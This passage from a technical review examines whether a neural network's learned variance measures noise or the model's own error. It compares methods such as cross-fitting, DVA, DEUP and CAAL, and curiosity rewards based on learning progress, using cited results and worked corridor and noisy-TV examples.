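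*Amplitude Uncertainties Everywhere All at Once* (2025) describes this kind of coupling as making the optimisation more convoluted. In its test on data without noise, natural parameters gave a narrower range of variances but the least accurate predictions. The ordinary NLL gave the most accurate predictions, with the squared error in between. In Jordahn and colleagues' tests, natural parameters did about as well as the ordinary NLL. These comparisons test the change of outputs without the Bayesian regularisation, and they give little reason to expect much from that change alone.

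Changing the outputs does not change the Gaussian or its likelihood. For any given mean, the best variance is still n + b².

### Fitting the variance to errors on held-out data

All of these methods can still fit the variance to errors on the data used to train the mean. Those errors are too small if the mean has fitted some of the noise. Two papers from 2026 instead use errors on held-out data, which was not used to train the mean.

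Jordahn and colleagues train a network without a learned variance, then freeze it so that fitting the variance doesn't change the mean. They collect each layer's outputs on held-out examples and, using the NLL, fit a linear function for each layer that predicts the variance from those outputs. The final forecast averages the resulting Gaussians, which all have the same mean. This resembles Nix and Weigend's second phase, but it uses the earlier layers as well as the last and omits the final joint training. Intermediate layers usually gave better variances than the last one, which supports the concern that a network discards information that isn't needed to predict the mean.

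They compared the method with the alternatives on three kinds of data. To make the comparison fair, they multiplied each alternative's variances by a constant fitted to the same held-out data, because without this correction the likelihoods were extremely poor. The table gives the average NLL on test data, where lower is better:

| Method | Energy of a molecule | Age from a photograph | House prices in California |
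|---|---|---|---|
| Constant variance | −2.85 | 3.43 | 0.663 |
| NLL | −2.93 | 3.37 | 0.546 |
| Natural parameters | −2.98 | 3.41 | 0.596 |
| β-NLL | −2.86 | 3.32 | 0.434 |
| Faithful | −2.32 | 3.60 | 0.494 |
| Variance fitted afterwards | −3.46 | 3.25 | 0.519 |

Fitting the variance afterwards worked best on most of the tasks, though β-NLL did better on the house prices. On one molecular task, 200 held-out examples, about 0.2% of the size of the training set, were enough for it to beat the networks that had learned the variance during training. It also worked on two large chemistry models that had already been trained on 100 million molecules, for which retraining with a new loss was not feasible.

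Jordahn and colleagues suspect that earlier researchers saw poor means because they stopped training when the validation NLL was lowest, which may be before the network has finished learning the mean. That could explain part of Seitzer and colleagues' results, since they chose their settings by likelihood, but not their result on the sine curve, where the network still had a poor mean after 10 million updates.

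*Cross-Fitting for Neural Posterior Estimation* (Regier, 2026) addresses a scientific problem in which a network infers hidden quantities from an observation, such as a distant galaxy's true shape from its image. A simulator produces the observation from those quantities. Several values may fit the same observation, so the network predicts a distribution over them. The spread of that distribution corresponds to the noise variance n.

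Cross-fitting gets held-out errors for every example without setting any data aside permanently:

1. Divide the data into ten parts.
2. Train ten mean networks with the squared error, each on nine of the parts.
3. Use each network to predict the part it did not see, and record the errors.
4. Train a separate network to predict the distribution of these errors.

Regier measured overconfidence by dividing each squared error on new data by the predicted variance and averaging. The result should be 1, and a higher figure means that the variance is too small. These are results for a problem with 200 hidden quantities and 10,000 simulated examples:

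| Training | Squared error divided by predicted variance | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|
| NLL | 1.095 | 0.234 |
| β-NLL, β = 1 | 1.082 | 0.233 |
| Stop-gradient loss | 1.090 | 0.235 |
| Separate mean, variance fitted to training errors | 1.150 | 0.212 |
| Cross-fitting | 0.993 | 0.212 |
| Exact answer | 1.000 | 0.200 |

The stop-gradient loss is adapted from Stirn and colleagues' method, but it still lets variance gradients reach the shared layers. Neither this loss nor β-NLL removed the overconfidence, because both still fit the variance to errors on the training data. Comparing the fourth and fifth rows isolates this cause, since their means are equally accurate and they differ only in whether the mean networks were trained on the examples whose errors were used to fit the variance.

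On a problem about galaxies distorted by gravity, cross-fitting reduced the average squared error from 0.124 to 0.050 and the overconfidence from 1.196 to 1.025, but training took about an hour instead of seven and a half minutes. Regier notes that the advantage disappears if a simulator is fast enough to supply fresh examples at every step, since the network then never sees the same example twice. The advantage was also negligible in problems with only two hidden quantities.

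Regier also tried averaging many ordinary networks, which made the forecasts underconfident, as the earlier algebra for ensembles would predict.

### Why held-out errors still include what the model has not learned

Regier proves two results that explain what held-out data can and can't do. For a given input, the expected squared error on a new outcome exceeds the expected squared error on the training outcome by

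2·Cov(y, μ)

where Cov(y, μ) is the covariance between the training outcome and the prediction. It measures how far the prediction has followed the noise in that outcome. The other result is that the expected squared error on held-out data is the familiar sum, n + b².

In the corridor with four positions, a curve that passes through every recorded reading moves one for one with the noise in those readings. The covariance is therefore the noise variance, 9, and the squared error is 18 higher on new readings than on the old ones, which is immediately visible on held-out data. A flat line at 20 does not follow the noise, so the covariance is zero and the held-out variance is still 25.

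Held-out data can therefore show when a prediction has overfitted to the particular outcomes in its training data. An underfitted mean makes the same error on training and held-out data, so comparing the two doesn't reveal it. Even for the overfitted curve, half of the held-out variance of 18 comes from error in the predicted mean rather than noise.

In one of Regier's test problems, cross-fitting with a flexible density instead of a Gaussian had an average squared error of 0.045. The exact answer would have given 0.017, so more than 60% of the error was reducible. The overconfidence measure was 1.068, which means the predicted variances were nearly right as forecasts of error, even though most of that error was reducible.

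The molecular results support the same conclusion. The energies come from quantum-chemical calculations that give the same answer each time for the same arrangement of atoms, so there is very little noise to learn. Yet Jordahn and colleagues found that ranking molecules by predicted variance was very close to ranking them by actual error. They call this variance aleatoric uncertainty, but on these data it must mainly reflect the model's own error.

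Better calibration can be a disadvantage for a curious agent rewarded with squared error minus learned variance. New observations are held-out data until the model trains on them, so a variance that correctly predicts the errors on them brings the average reward to zero. The overfitted corridor model earlier gave an average reward of 18. A variance fitted to held-out errors would remove the 9 units that come from noise, but also the 9 that come from reducible error.

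Stirn and colleagues found a way to subtract the model's own error from its learned variance, but it requires extra data. They trained one model on clean images of handwritten digits and another on copies with added noise whose pattern depended on the digit. They treated the variance learned from the clean images as the model's own error. Subtracting it from the variance learned from the noisy images recovered the pattern of the noise.

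In the corridor, a model trained on noise-free readings that also predicted 16 would learn a variance of 16, and 25 − 16 gives the correct noise variance of 9. This works only if both models make equally large errors. If the clean model predicted 18, it would learn a variance of 4, and the estimated noise variance would be 21. Such an overestimate is plausible because clean data usually make the mean easier to learn.

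For the gene-silencing data, Stirn and colleagues used averages of repeated experiments in place of clean data. An average of three measurements still has a third of the noise variance of a single measurement, so the subtraction would underestimate the noise. An agent could use the method in a simulator whose noise the programmer can switch off, but not in an environment where every observation is noisy and nothing repeats.

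### Giving difficult examples more weight

Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Homoscedasticity*, go further than removing the division by v and give uncertain points extra weight. They study datasets in which some outcomes are rare, such as photographs labelled with people's ages, which may include few 80-year-olds. In their viral protein data, the share of working variants falls from about 10% to 0.3% once there are six or more mutations, and researchers want to find the rare working variants.

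They show why the NLL is a poor choice here. If the variance output reaches the squared error of a difficult example, the mean's gradient has size |e|/e² = 1/|e|. An example with an error of 10 then gets a tenth of the correction that an example with an error of 1 gets. Their method, DUO, trains the mean with

(1 + w·sg(σ))·½(y − μ)²

where σ is the predicted standard deviation and w is larger for rarer outcomes. The variance trains with the NLL while the mean is held constant. DUO also adjusts the network's features according to how much the predicted distributions of different examples overlap.

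Zhou and colleagues report the best results for rare examples on two of their three measures across three datasets, and competitive results on the third. This is evidence for the method as a whole, and the extra weight for rare outcomes or the adjusted features could account for much of the improvement.

Here σ is useful partly because it includes absorbed error. Zhou and colleagues expect a high σ for a clear photograph of an 80-year-old because there are few similar examples. But σ is also high for a blurred photograph, and the loss treats both cases the same way. Suppose a model has half learned a corridor and fully learned a TV, and assigns both a variance of 25. With w = 1, each would get six times the basic weight, which speeds up learning in the corridor but amplifies noise at the TV. A world model would also need a replacement for w, since Zhou and colleagues calculate it by sorting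 single-number outcomes into bins, which is hard to do with images.

### When less weight for uncertain points helps

*HALO* (Cataldo, 2026) reports that learning a variance often improves the mean, which suggests that giving less weight to uncertain points is not always harmful. Cataldo added an output for the spread of the forecast to three recent neural networks for forecasting electricity prices, then retrained them. Over five markets and two measures of error, the forecasts improved in 28 of 30 comparisons. The average squared error fell by 2.6%, 3.7% and 16.5% for the three networks.

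There is a good statistical reason to expect this when the noise varies. Suppose two sensors measure the same quantity, with noise variances of 1 and 9. The plain average has a variance of (1 + 9)/4 = 2.5. Weighting each reading by the inverse of its variance gives weights of 0.9 and 0.1, and the variance of the average falls to 0.9. Sluijterman and colleagues cite the general result that, with enough data, no other consistent estimator has a lower variance than maximum likelihood, which takes the noise into account.

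The benefit depends on v being the noise variance. Suppose both sensors have a noise variance of 1, but the model assigns a variance of 9 to one of them because it predicts that sensor badly. The weights are again 0.9 and 0.1, and the result has a variance of 0.82, whereas equal weights would have given 0.5. As Sluijterman and colleagues put it, a model with a bad mean concentrates on regions of high accuracy instead of regions of low noise. Down-weighting therefore helps most when the mean is already good and the noise differs a lot between inputs.

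Cataldo explains why his results differ from those of Stirn and colleagues by pointing out that electricity prices are much more volatile at some times than at others. Some of Stirn and colleagues' data also had noise that varied with the input, so his claim that their models had no such signal to learn from is not quite right. The two papers also disagree less than they seem to, because Cataldo trained two of his three networks with β-NLL (β = 0.5) instead of the ordinary NLL, and this is the loss that beat the squared-error network on Stirn and colleagues' gene-silencing data.

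Some of the improvement may come from resistance to extreme values, which a simpler loss might also provide. If the predicted standard deviation follows the size of the error, occasional price spikes influence the mean much less with β = 0.5 than with the squared error.

Each of Cataldo's figures comes from a single training run, so chance could account for some of the smaller improvements. For one network in the German market, changing the training settings alone raised the squared error by 6%, from 0.451 to 0.479. But the same network also improved on average with its original settings, so the extra tuning does not explain the result. Cataldo measured only the accuracy of the point forecasts, so the experiments don't show whether the learned spread was noise or whether it was too small.

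Varying noise can't explain every case. In the 2025 test of natural parameters, the ordinary NLL beat the squared error on noiseless data. In Jordahn and colleagues' tests, it reduced the average absolute error on California house prices from 0.308 to 0.291 but raised it on the molecular energies from 5.64 to 5.89. One possible explanation is that giving less weight to difficult points lets a network fit the easier majority more closely, so the average absolute error can fall even if a few difficult predictions get worse. That trade-off may be acceptable in forecasting, but it could be bad for an agent whose difficult predictions include the moment when its hand touches an object.

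## 2022 to 2026: testing whether learned variance measures noise

Most of the work on training corrections judged a learned variance by how well it forecast the model's errors. A variance of n + b² passes that test, however much of it is reducible error. To test whether the variance measures noise, researchers have to compare it with noise they already know, usually because they added it to the data themselves. *One step closer to unbiased aleatoric uncertainty estimation* (Zhang, Ma and colleagues, 2023) pointed out that papers claiming to separate noise from reducible uncertainty had often reported prediction accuracy instead.

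### Adding a known amount of noise

Zhang and colleagues derived the same formula, n + b², and tested it on the curve x(1 + sin x). They drew 1,000 points with x between 1 and 9 and added Gaussian noise of the same variance everywhere. They trained the mean with the squared error, then fitted a single variance to the remaining errors. They used an ensemble of five networks and a Bayesian neural network, which has a probability distribution over its weights. The table gives the average estimates over five seeds, along with those of their own method, denoising variance attenuation (DVA):

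| True noise variance | Bayesian network, standard | Bayesian network, DVA | Ensemble, standard | Ensemble, DVA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.41 | 1.12 | 2.53 | 1.77 |
| 1 | 3.20 | 1.87 | 2.60 | 2.28 |
| 2 | 4.02 | 2.54 | 4.72 | 3.48 |
| 8 | 10.35 | 9.03 | 10.54 | 9.34 |

With the Bayesian network, the standard estimate was 1.9 to 2.4 too high at every noise level. The formula predicts a roughly constant excess if the mean is about equally wrong at each level. The estimate was therefore nearly five times the true noise when there was little noise, but only 29% too high when there was a lot. A reducible error of about 2 is large for a smooth curve with 1,000 data points, so a better-trained network would probably have overestimated the noise by much less.

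### Guessing the noise in each outcome

DVA leaves the trained mean alone and guesses the noise in each recorded outcome:

1. Give each data point i a guess gᵢ, and subtract s·gᵢ from its outcome, where s is the size of the noise.
2. Adjust s and the guesses to bring the corrected outcomes closer to the model's predictions.
3. After each update, shift and rescale the guesses so that they average zero and their squares average one.

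The noise estimate is s². The third step relies on noise averaging out over many data points. If the noise variance is the same everywhere, the best value is

s² = average of e² − (average of e)²

With enough data, this approaches n + (average of b²) − (average of b)². DVA therefore removes only the part of the error that all the points share. If a model predicts 4 too low everywhere in a corridor with a noise variance of 9, DVA lowers the estimate from 25 to the correct 9. But if the model predicts 20 everywhere when the true means are 16 and 24, its errors average to zero and the estimate stays at 25.

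When the noise varies with the input, DVA rescales the guesses separately in each of ten segments of the input range. This should help where the model errs in one direction throughout a segment. On the same curve with varying noise, DVA came closer to the truth than the standard method in seven of eight comparisons. It did poorly around x = 8, which Zhang and colleagues attributed to bias in the predicted mean.

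The formula doesn't fully explain why DVA did better. A network trained with squared error can shift all its predictions by a constant, so its average error on the training data should be close to zero, and DVA should change very little. But in the table, DVA removed more than half of the Bayesian network's excess.

A test on photographs of indoor scenes shows the mismatch more clearly. Zhang and colleagues took a network that already estimated depth and added noise with variances of 0.01, 0.25 and 1 to the recorded depths. The standard method estimated the noise variance as 0.105, 0.344 and 1.093, while DVA estimated it as 0.021, 0.281 and 1.056. Since the network stayed the same, the formula predicts that DVA will lower the estimate by the same amount each time, but the reduction fell from 0.084 to 0.037 as the added noise increased. Perhaps training ended before the guesses fully matched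 the errors, which would leave s² too low. That helps when the standard estimate is too high, but it is not a dependable way to remove reducible error.

World models also have noise in their inputs, because a noisy sensor affects both the current observation and the next one. DVA generally can't separate input noise from outcome noise. If the outcome equals the input and each has a noise variance of 2, any split of the total variance, 4, fits the data equally well. For a simulated system that changes over time, Zhang and colleagues assumed that the input and the outcome had the same noise. DVA then estimated a variance of 1.06 and the standard method estimated 1.87, when the true variance was 0.5.

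### Different models trained on the same data

Noise is a property of the data, so noise estimates from different models trained on the same data should agree. Valdenegro-Toro and Saromo Mori (2022), in *A Deeper Look into Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Disentanglement*, compared several methods on 1,000 points from the curve x·sin(x), with noise that grew with x. Beyond the end of the training data, the learned variance of a single network kept rising, as the true noise did, but it stayed constant for an ensemble and for a network that samples its weights at random (Flipout).

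They called it unexpected that aleatoric uncertainty depended on the model. The formula makes this less surprising, because b² differs between models. But the clearest differences appeared where the models had no training data to constrain the variance. Their comparison also relied on plots of the regression results rather than a measured distance from the known noise, so it is weak evidence about absorbed error.

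Jiménez and colleagues measured the distance between learned and true noise on a curve that is hard to learn on the left and noisy on the right. They tried eight methods with 50, 100 and 500 data points. For an ensemble, going from 100 to 500 points reduced the average distance from 0.235 to 0.122. The estimates improved on the right, but the ensemble kept overestimating the noise on the left. The researchers suggest that the data there lie roughly symmetrically around the wrong mean, so the model's error looks like noise however many points there are.

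When a learned variance stayed constant as the data grew, Kendall and Gal took this as a sign that it measured noise. In this experiment, the learned variance stayed high in a region with almost no noise, so constancy alone is poor evidence that it measures noise.

Jiménez and colleagues also checked whether a better ensemble would reveal the error. They drew 20 new datasets and trained ten networks on each, so that the 200 networks differed in their data as well as their starting weights. Their predictions differed more than those of an ordinary ensemble, but with more data the differences shrank even where the average prediction remained far from the curve.

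The researchers repeated the comparison on records of New York taxi trips, where nobody knows the true noise. They used the variance that five networks learned from all 1.2 million training trips as a substitute, and compared it with the variance that other networks learned from 1% of the trips. For an ensemble, the average variances differed by only 0.0004, or about 0.3%. The difference was larger where the predicted means were less accurate. The substitute also includes any error the networks trained on all the trips still make, so this test can detect only absorbed error that a hundred times more data would remove.

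Jiménez and colleagues recommend assessing a model's bias separately, through held-out validation or expert knowledge. But held-out errors also include noise, so estimating the bias from them requires knowing how much noise there is.

### When a correct prediction is only luck

The largest of these comparisons, *A Ground-Truth Framework for Uncertainty Disentanglement with Posterior Risk* (Wizgall, Tirpitz and colleagues, 2026), tested 17 methods on 13 datasets with real inputs and artificial outcomes. Because the researchers generated the outcomes, they knew the noise and could calculate which underlying functions remained plausible given the data. Most methods tracked the spread of those functions but did not capture the bias in their predictions. Two methods related to Gaussian processes came closest to the correct uncertainties.

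Wizgall and colleagues also object to measuring epistemic uncertainty by the gap to a single true function, as b² does. If a model predicts correctly by luck where it has no data, b² is zero, although this can't be determined from the data. They instead average the squared gap over all functions that are still plausible.

Suppose an agent has never entered a corridor whose true mean is equally likely to be 16 or 24, and its model predicts 16. Then b² is 0 if the true mean is 16 and 64 if it is 24, so its average is 32. Half of this is the variance of the two possible means around their average, 20, and the other half is the squared distance from 20 to the prediction.

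This measure works better than b² for unvisited places. Where data are plentiful, nearly all the plausible functions agree on the true mean, so the average approaches b². The objection therefore matters little for absorbed error, which arises where the model has data it has not fitted.

### Results for classification

In classification the outcome is a category, so the split of squared error into n and b² does not carry over directly. Valdenegro-Toro and Saromo Mori also tested their methods on photographs of faces, each labelled for emotion by ten people. In the examples they examined, Flipout's estimate of epistemic uncertainty was zero, and all the uncertainty was classed as aleatoric. *Measuring Orthogonality as the Blind-Spot of Uncertainty Disentanglement* (2024) found that neither of two common approaches could separate the two kinds of uncertainty. It warns that strict regularisation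 might increase a model's estimate of aleatoric uncertainty instead of epistemic.

*Can we trust our models?* (2026), a reply to Jiménez and colleagues, agrees that the spread of a model's predictions can't include bias if the model is "epistemically calibrated", but argues that the estimates can then still be trusted locally. The two papers disagree partly because they define "bias" differently. Jiménez and colleagues define it relative to the true probability, while the reply averages over cases where the model makes the same prediction. Users must also still establish that their model is calibrated in the reply's sense.

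### Predicting the error and measuring the noise separately

To measure what a model has not learned, *DEUP* (Lahlou, Jain and colleagues, 2021) trains a second model to predict the main model's error at each input, then subtracts an estimate of the noise. If both estimates are right, the remainder is b², including any error that all the members of an ensemble would share, which their disagreement would miss.

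The second model has to learn from errors on data that the main model has not trained on. A learner that keeps collecting data needs no extra data for this, because it can record the main model's error on each new outcome before training on it. But the error on an input usually falls once the main model has trained on that outcome, so the second model cannot predict the error from the input alone. Lahlou and colleagues therefore also give it information such as how densely the training data cover the region around the input and how much an ensemble disagrees there.

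They describe three ways to get the noise estimate:

- If the outcomes have no noise, subtract nothing.
- If the learner can observe several outcomes for the same input, use their variance, with the usual correction for estimating the mean from the same outcomes.
- If neither is possible, subtract nothing and accept that the result is too high.

The noise estimate can sometimes come from another source, such as a laboratory instrument's stated margin of error. For a robot, however, a sensor's margin of error would not include randomness in the environment.

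The third option is harmless for ranking inputs if the noise is about the same everywhere, since subtracting a constant doesn't change the order. It fails with a noisy TV, where the method just predicts the reward that plain curiosity would give. Substituting the learned variance would not help either, because in the half-trained corridor the second model's predicted error and the learned variance would both be 25, and their difference would be zero. The method needs a noise estimate that does not depend on the main model's errors.

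Lahlou and colleagues also argue that bias matters to a learner that chooses its own data. Regularisation and limited training can stop a neural network from using all its capacity, and more data in a badly predicted region can change what the network learns there.

### Choosing which labels to buy

In active learning, a model chooses which data points researchers should measure or label next. Of the settings that have been measured, this is the closest to curiosity, because the model's uncertainty affects what it learns from. It is easier than curiosity, because the learner can pick any point from a known pool without having to travel to it.

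Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *CAAL*, used learned variance to choose points for predicting properties of air pollution particles from routine measurements. Their main data came from 1,000 simulated scenarios. The learner started with 100 labelled scenarios and chose 30 more in each of 20 rounds. Its score for a point was

disagreement × (1 − learned variance)^k

Both quantities come from an ensemble and are rescaled to run from 0 to 1 over the unlabelled points. The exponent k controls how strongly the score discounts points with high variance, and was 1 in the main experiments. The mean was trained with squared error and the variance with negative log-likelihood (NLL). The NLL had a weight of 0.1 and a stop-gradient on the mean, but its gradients still reached the shared layers.

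The researchers measured accuracy by R², the share of the variation in the outcomes that the model explains. These are the best scores that each strategy reached:

| Strategy | Best R² |
|---|---|
| Lowest learned variance | 0.618 |
| Highest learned variance | 0.704 |
| Highest sum of disagreement and learned variance | 0.725 |
| Random choice | 0.731 |
| Highest disagreement | 0.737 |
| CAAL | 0.762 |

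Choosing the points with the lowest learned variance worked worst, even though their labels should be the cleanest if learned variance measures noise. Clean labels help little when the model already predicts them well. Random choice beat three of the strategies, including choosing directly by high or low learned variance.

The differences at the top of the table are less certain. A model trained on all the data scored 0.697, which is 0.035 below the best score for random choice. That gap is larger than CAAL's lead over either random choice or disagreement. Taking the best score over many rounds probably favours every strategy in the table.

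Jiang and colleagues varied the exponent k and found that values from about 1 to 5 worked well. Setting k = 0.5 did not filter out some high-variance points, and the results were worse. With k = 10, accuracy dropped noticeably, which they attributed to the learner avoiding points that were noisy but informative.

They also repeated the comparison with different training losses:

| Training loss | Disagreement | Disagreement with discount (CAAL) | Random choice |
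|---|---|---|---|
| NLL | 0.721 | 0.730 | 0.730 |
| Squared error plus a tenth of the NLL | 0.727 | 0.754 | 0.715 |
| β-NLL, β = 0.5 | 0.740 | 0.714 | 0.728 |
| β-NLL, β = 1 | 0.712 | 0.699 | 0.716 |
| Faithful | 0.741 | 0.742 | 0.715 |
| Natural parameters | 0.601 | 0.562 | 0.656 |
| Jiang and colleagues' loss | 0.737 | 0.762 | 0.731 |

Discounting points with high variance raised the score with three loss functions, lowered it with three others and made almost no difference with the faithful method. The data were the same throughout, so whether the discount helped depended on how the network had learned its variance. On field measurements from the Beijing region, CAAL again scored highest, at 0.734, compared with 0.723 for random choice and 0.719 for disagreement.

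### Useful without being pure noise

Learned variance can be useful even if it doesn't measure noise alone, and these results support that as a reasonable reply to its critics. A learner on a limited budget may do well to skip points that its model would still predict badly after training on them, whether because of noise or because the network is too small. MOPO's penalty similarly works better because it includes the model's own error. Jiang and colleagues describe the learned variance as an indicator of how reliable a sample is for learning, and such an indicator can work even if it mixes noise with model error.

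But the mixture can also lead the learner away from the point it most needs. Suppose it can choose among three places, and its ensemble shares an error in the corridor:

| Place | True noise | Learned variance | Disagreement | Score with learned variance | Score with true noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corridor | 9 | 27 | 2 | 0 | 0.76 |
| Noisy TV | 25 | 25 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Quiet room | 4 | 5 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

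The scores use CAAL's formula with k = 1. The corridor has 18 units of reducible error and the quiet room has only 1, but the corridor scores zero because its learned variance is the highest of the three. If the formula used the true noise instead of the learned variance, the learner would choose the corridor first.

Success at choosing data therefore doesn't show what the variance measures. Wizgall and colleagues argue that in indirect tests generally, a method can do well on a task without estimating epistemic uncertainty correctly, and that even a perfect estimate may not solve the task.

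### A test that would detect absorbed error

A direct test needs known noise and a region that the network can learn but finds difficult. It could use a curve with four regions, combining an easy or difficult mean with low or high noise. Suppose the mean is flat in the easy regions and follows a rapid wave between −1 and 1 in the difficult ones. A network that draws a flat line through the wave then has an average reducible error of 0.50:

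| Region | True noise | Learned variance before the network learns the wave | Learned variance afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat, quiet | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Flat, noisy | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Wave, quiet | 0.01 | 0.51 | 0.01 |
| Wave, noisy | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.50 |

Researchers would train networks on, for example, 100, 1,000 and 10,000 points. At each size they would measure the learned variance, the ensemble disagreement and the true b² at new inputs. They can calculate b² because they know the curve. They should report each region separately, since too much variance in one region can cancel too little in another. If the learned variance exceeds the noise by about b², it includes the network's own error. If the learned variance is below the noise, the network has probably overfitted.

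A control network trained with the squared error would show whether the data are enough to learn the wave. If it learns the wave and the NLL network does not, the loss is responsible. The researchers should also vary the training length and regularisation with the amount of data fixed, because more data may not improve a poor fit.

The same curve could test an active learner. As in the earlier three-room maze, one version of the learner would subtract the learned variance from its predicted error, and another would subtract the true noise.

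## Rewarding falling error, from 1991 to 2026

An agent that subtracts noise from its prediction error has to estimate the noise, and a learned variance may include the model's own mistakes. A reward for learning progress avoids this estimate by comparing the model's error with its error at an earlier time. If training changes the gap between the prediction and the true mean from b₁ to b₂, the average squared error falls by

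(n + b₁²) − (n + b₂²) = b₁² − b₂²

The noise cancels because both errors include it. In the half-trained corridor, the error falls from 25 to 9 as the model learns the true mean, so the rewards add up to 16, all of the reducible error. At the fully learned TV, the error stays at 25 and the agent gets no reward.

### Schmidhuber's proposal

Schmidhuber (1991), in *Curious Model-Building Control Systems*, proposed rewarding an agent for falling prediction error, three years before Nix and Weigend's variance network. He had rewarded his earlier agent for prediction error itself, so randomness would attract it. He wanted to prevent this and to make the agent learn easy things before hard ones. He argued that both goals require the system to learn what further learning would achieve.

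His design adds a second network, the confidence module, which in one version learns the expected squared error for each input. At each step, both networks train on the new observation. The reward is the confidence module's predicted error before this training minus its predicted error afterwards. Without discounting, the rewards from many visits to one place add up to the first predicted error minus the last. At a noisy TV, the predicted error eventually settles around the noise variance. Individual observations may still push it up or down, but the resulting rewards average to zero.

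Schmidhuber tested the idea in an artificial world with 100 states, where some reactions were random and others deterministic. The model's error on the deterministic reactions fell up to ten times faster than with random search, because the agent soon concentrated on states where the model could still improve. He did not compare this agent with one rewarded for error itself, so the test does not show how much of the gain came from rewarding progress.

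He also suggested training a network to predict the average change that learning makes to the world model's output, and rewarding the agent with the absolute value of that average. At the TV, upward and downward changes cancel before the agent takes the absolute value. In the corridor, the model predicts too low, so the changes are all upward and don't cancel.

*Unsupervised Learning of Efficient Exploration* (2026) describes choosing training goals by the absolute change in an agent's measured performance, so that getting worse counts as much as getting better. This can bring an agent back to skills it is losing, but taking absolute values before averaging stops chance fluctuations from canceling out. If a score is equally likely to rise or fall by 3, the average change is 0 but the average absolute change is 3.

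### Measuring twice on the same outcome

Another version measures the error on one outcome before and after training on it. Suppose the model correctly predicts 20 at the TV, the reading is 25, and training moves the prediction a tenth of the way, to 20.5. The squared error falls from 25 to 20.25, so the agent receives a reward of 4.75 even though the prediction has moved away from the true mean. With the same step size, the average reward in the half-trained corridor is also 4.75. In this simple case the reward is a fixed share of the squared error, as with plain curiosity.

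Bhaskara and Wang tested a reward of this kind in a grid of 30 by 30 cells. In one half, each cell showed a fixed pattern of 200 binary pixels. In the other half, each cell showed a new random pattern on every visit. The table gives the world model's error on the fixed half after 35,000 steps, averaged over five runs:

| How the agent chose where to go | Final error |
|---|---|
| Reward for prediction error | 7.114 |
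| Reward for the fall in error on the same outcome | 2.939 |
| Random movement | 2.348 |
| Reward for error minus a learned floor | 1.858 |
| Reward for error minus the true floor | 1.736 |

An agent rewarded for the fall in error avoided the worst effects of the trap, so a real network does not behave exactly as in the calculation above. But the agent still did worse on average than random movement, which was hard to beat in a grid without obstacles. Bhaskara and Wang attribute the poor result to the randomness of a single measurement.

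The last two rows resemble the comparison suggested earlier for the three-room maze, between subtracting estimated noise and subtracting the true noise. A second network produces the learned floor by predicting the world model's error just after each update. In the fixed half the true floor is zero, but the learned floor at first rose with the model's errors, which were still large, so it counted reducible error as noise, much as a learned variance does.

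The agent with the learned floor spent 70.9% of its last 5,000 steps in the fixed half, while the agent with the true floor spent 95.3% there. Yet the final error of the learned-floor agent's model was only about 7% higher. Absorbed error therefore did little harm in this grid, where neighbouring patterns were shifted copies of each other and the model could generalise between them. It could do more harm in a region that takes longer to learn.

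### Learning Progress Monitoring

Learning Progress Monitoring (LPM), the method that Hou and colleagues proposed, measures both errors on outcomes the model has not yet trained on. It works as follows:

1. The world model predicts the next observation. The agent averages the squared error over all components of the observation and takes the logarithm, which gives ε.
2. The agent stores the transition in a buffer for the world model, and stores ε in a short queue for a second network, the error model.
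3. At regular intervals, the world model trains on its buffer to predict the average next observation, as training with the squared error does. It has no variance output. The error model trains on the queue to predict ε from the observation and action. Since the queue contains errors from before the update, the error model learns how large the previous world model's error would have been.
4. On the next transitions, the reward is the error model's prediction minus the updated world model's ε. The reward is zero until the queue is full.

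The agent records each error before the model trains on that transition, so it gets no reward simply for memorising an outcome.

The logarithm makes the reward depend on relative improvement. Halving the error earns 0.69 whether it falls from 1.0 to 0.5 or from 0.001 to 0.0005. The agent can therefore keep earning rewards for tiny improvements in a place with almost no noise. It also earns less for removing the same reducible error from a noisier place. Removing 16 units from an error of 25 earns log(25/9) = 1.02, but removing 16 from an error of 116 earns 0.15.

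The logarithm can even give the reward the wrong sign when the observation is a single number. In the half-trained corridor, the squared error is 1 or 49, and its logarithm averages 1.95. With the correct mean, the squared error is always 9 and its logarithm is 2.20. The average squared error has fallen from 25 to 9, but the agent's reward is −0.25. In images the problem should be small, because the agent averages over thousands of pixels before taking the logarithm.

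### Opposite signs

Suppose the expected past error is 1.0 and the current error is 0.5. LPM gives a reward of log 1.0 − log 0.5 = +0.69. An agent that subtracts a learned variance still at 1.0 gets a reward of 0.5 − 1.0 = −0.5. A variance that lags behind the mean can therefore penalise the agent while its model is learning.

The learned variance and LPM's error model both estimate how large the error has recently been. Mavor-Parker and colleagues' agent, AMA, gets a reward when the error is larger than this estimate, and LPM's agent gets one when it is smaller. The table adds LPM's reward to the earlier AMA example, for an observation with many components, each with the corridor's or the TV's usual values. Both estimates start at 5, and AMA subtracts the full variance:

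| Place and stage | Average squared error | Estimate of past error | AMA's reward | LPM's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corridor, first visits | 25 | 5 | 20 | −1.61 |
| Corridor, estimate has caught up | 25 | 25 | 0 | 0 |
| Corridor, mean has just improved | 9 | 25 | −16 | +1.02 |
| Corridor, estimate has caught up again | 9 | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| TV, first visits | 25 | 5 | 20 | −1.61 |
| TV, estimate has caught up | 25 | 25 | 0 | 0 |

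LPM's reward has the right sign when the model improves, but AMA gives the better incentive to explore on the first visits. LPM's error model has no past errors to learn from in an unvisited place, so it extrapolates from familiar ones. If it predicts too little error, the agent gets a negative reward for entering. It can also predict too much: with a predicted error of 100 and an actual error of 25, the agent gets a reward of 1.39 before the model has learned anything there.

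Hou and colleagues' results for the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge suggest that a new region can be rewarding in practice. LPM's reward had been declining but rose sharply when the agent entered an unseen part of the game after about 20 million steps. The rise could mean that the model was learning quickly or that the error model had predicted too much error.

### The theorem on information gain

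Hou and colleagues also relate their reward to information gain, which measures how much a dataset D changes a learner's beliefs about its model's parameters, θ. It is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one distribution departs from another, between the beliefs after seeing D and those before. They assume that the probability of the data depends on the parameters only through the mean squared error:

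log p(D | θ) = −c log MSE(θ) + constant

where c is positive. They then define an idealised reward:

r = (average of log MSE(θ) under the earlier beliefs) − log MSE(θ_D)

Here θ_D stands for the trained parameters, whose log-likelihood must be at least the average under the later beliefs. The theorem says that

r ≥ information gain / c

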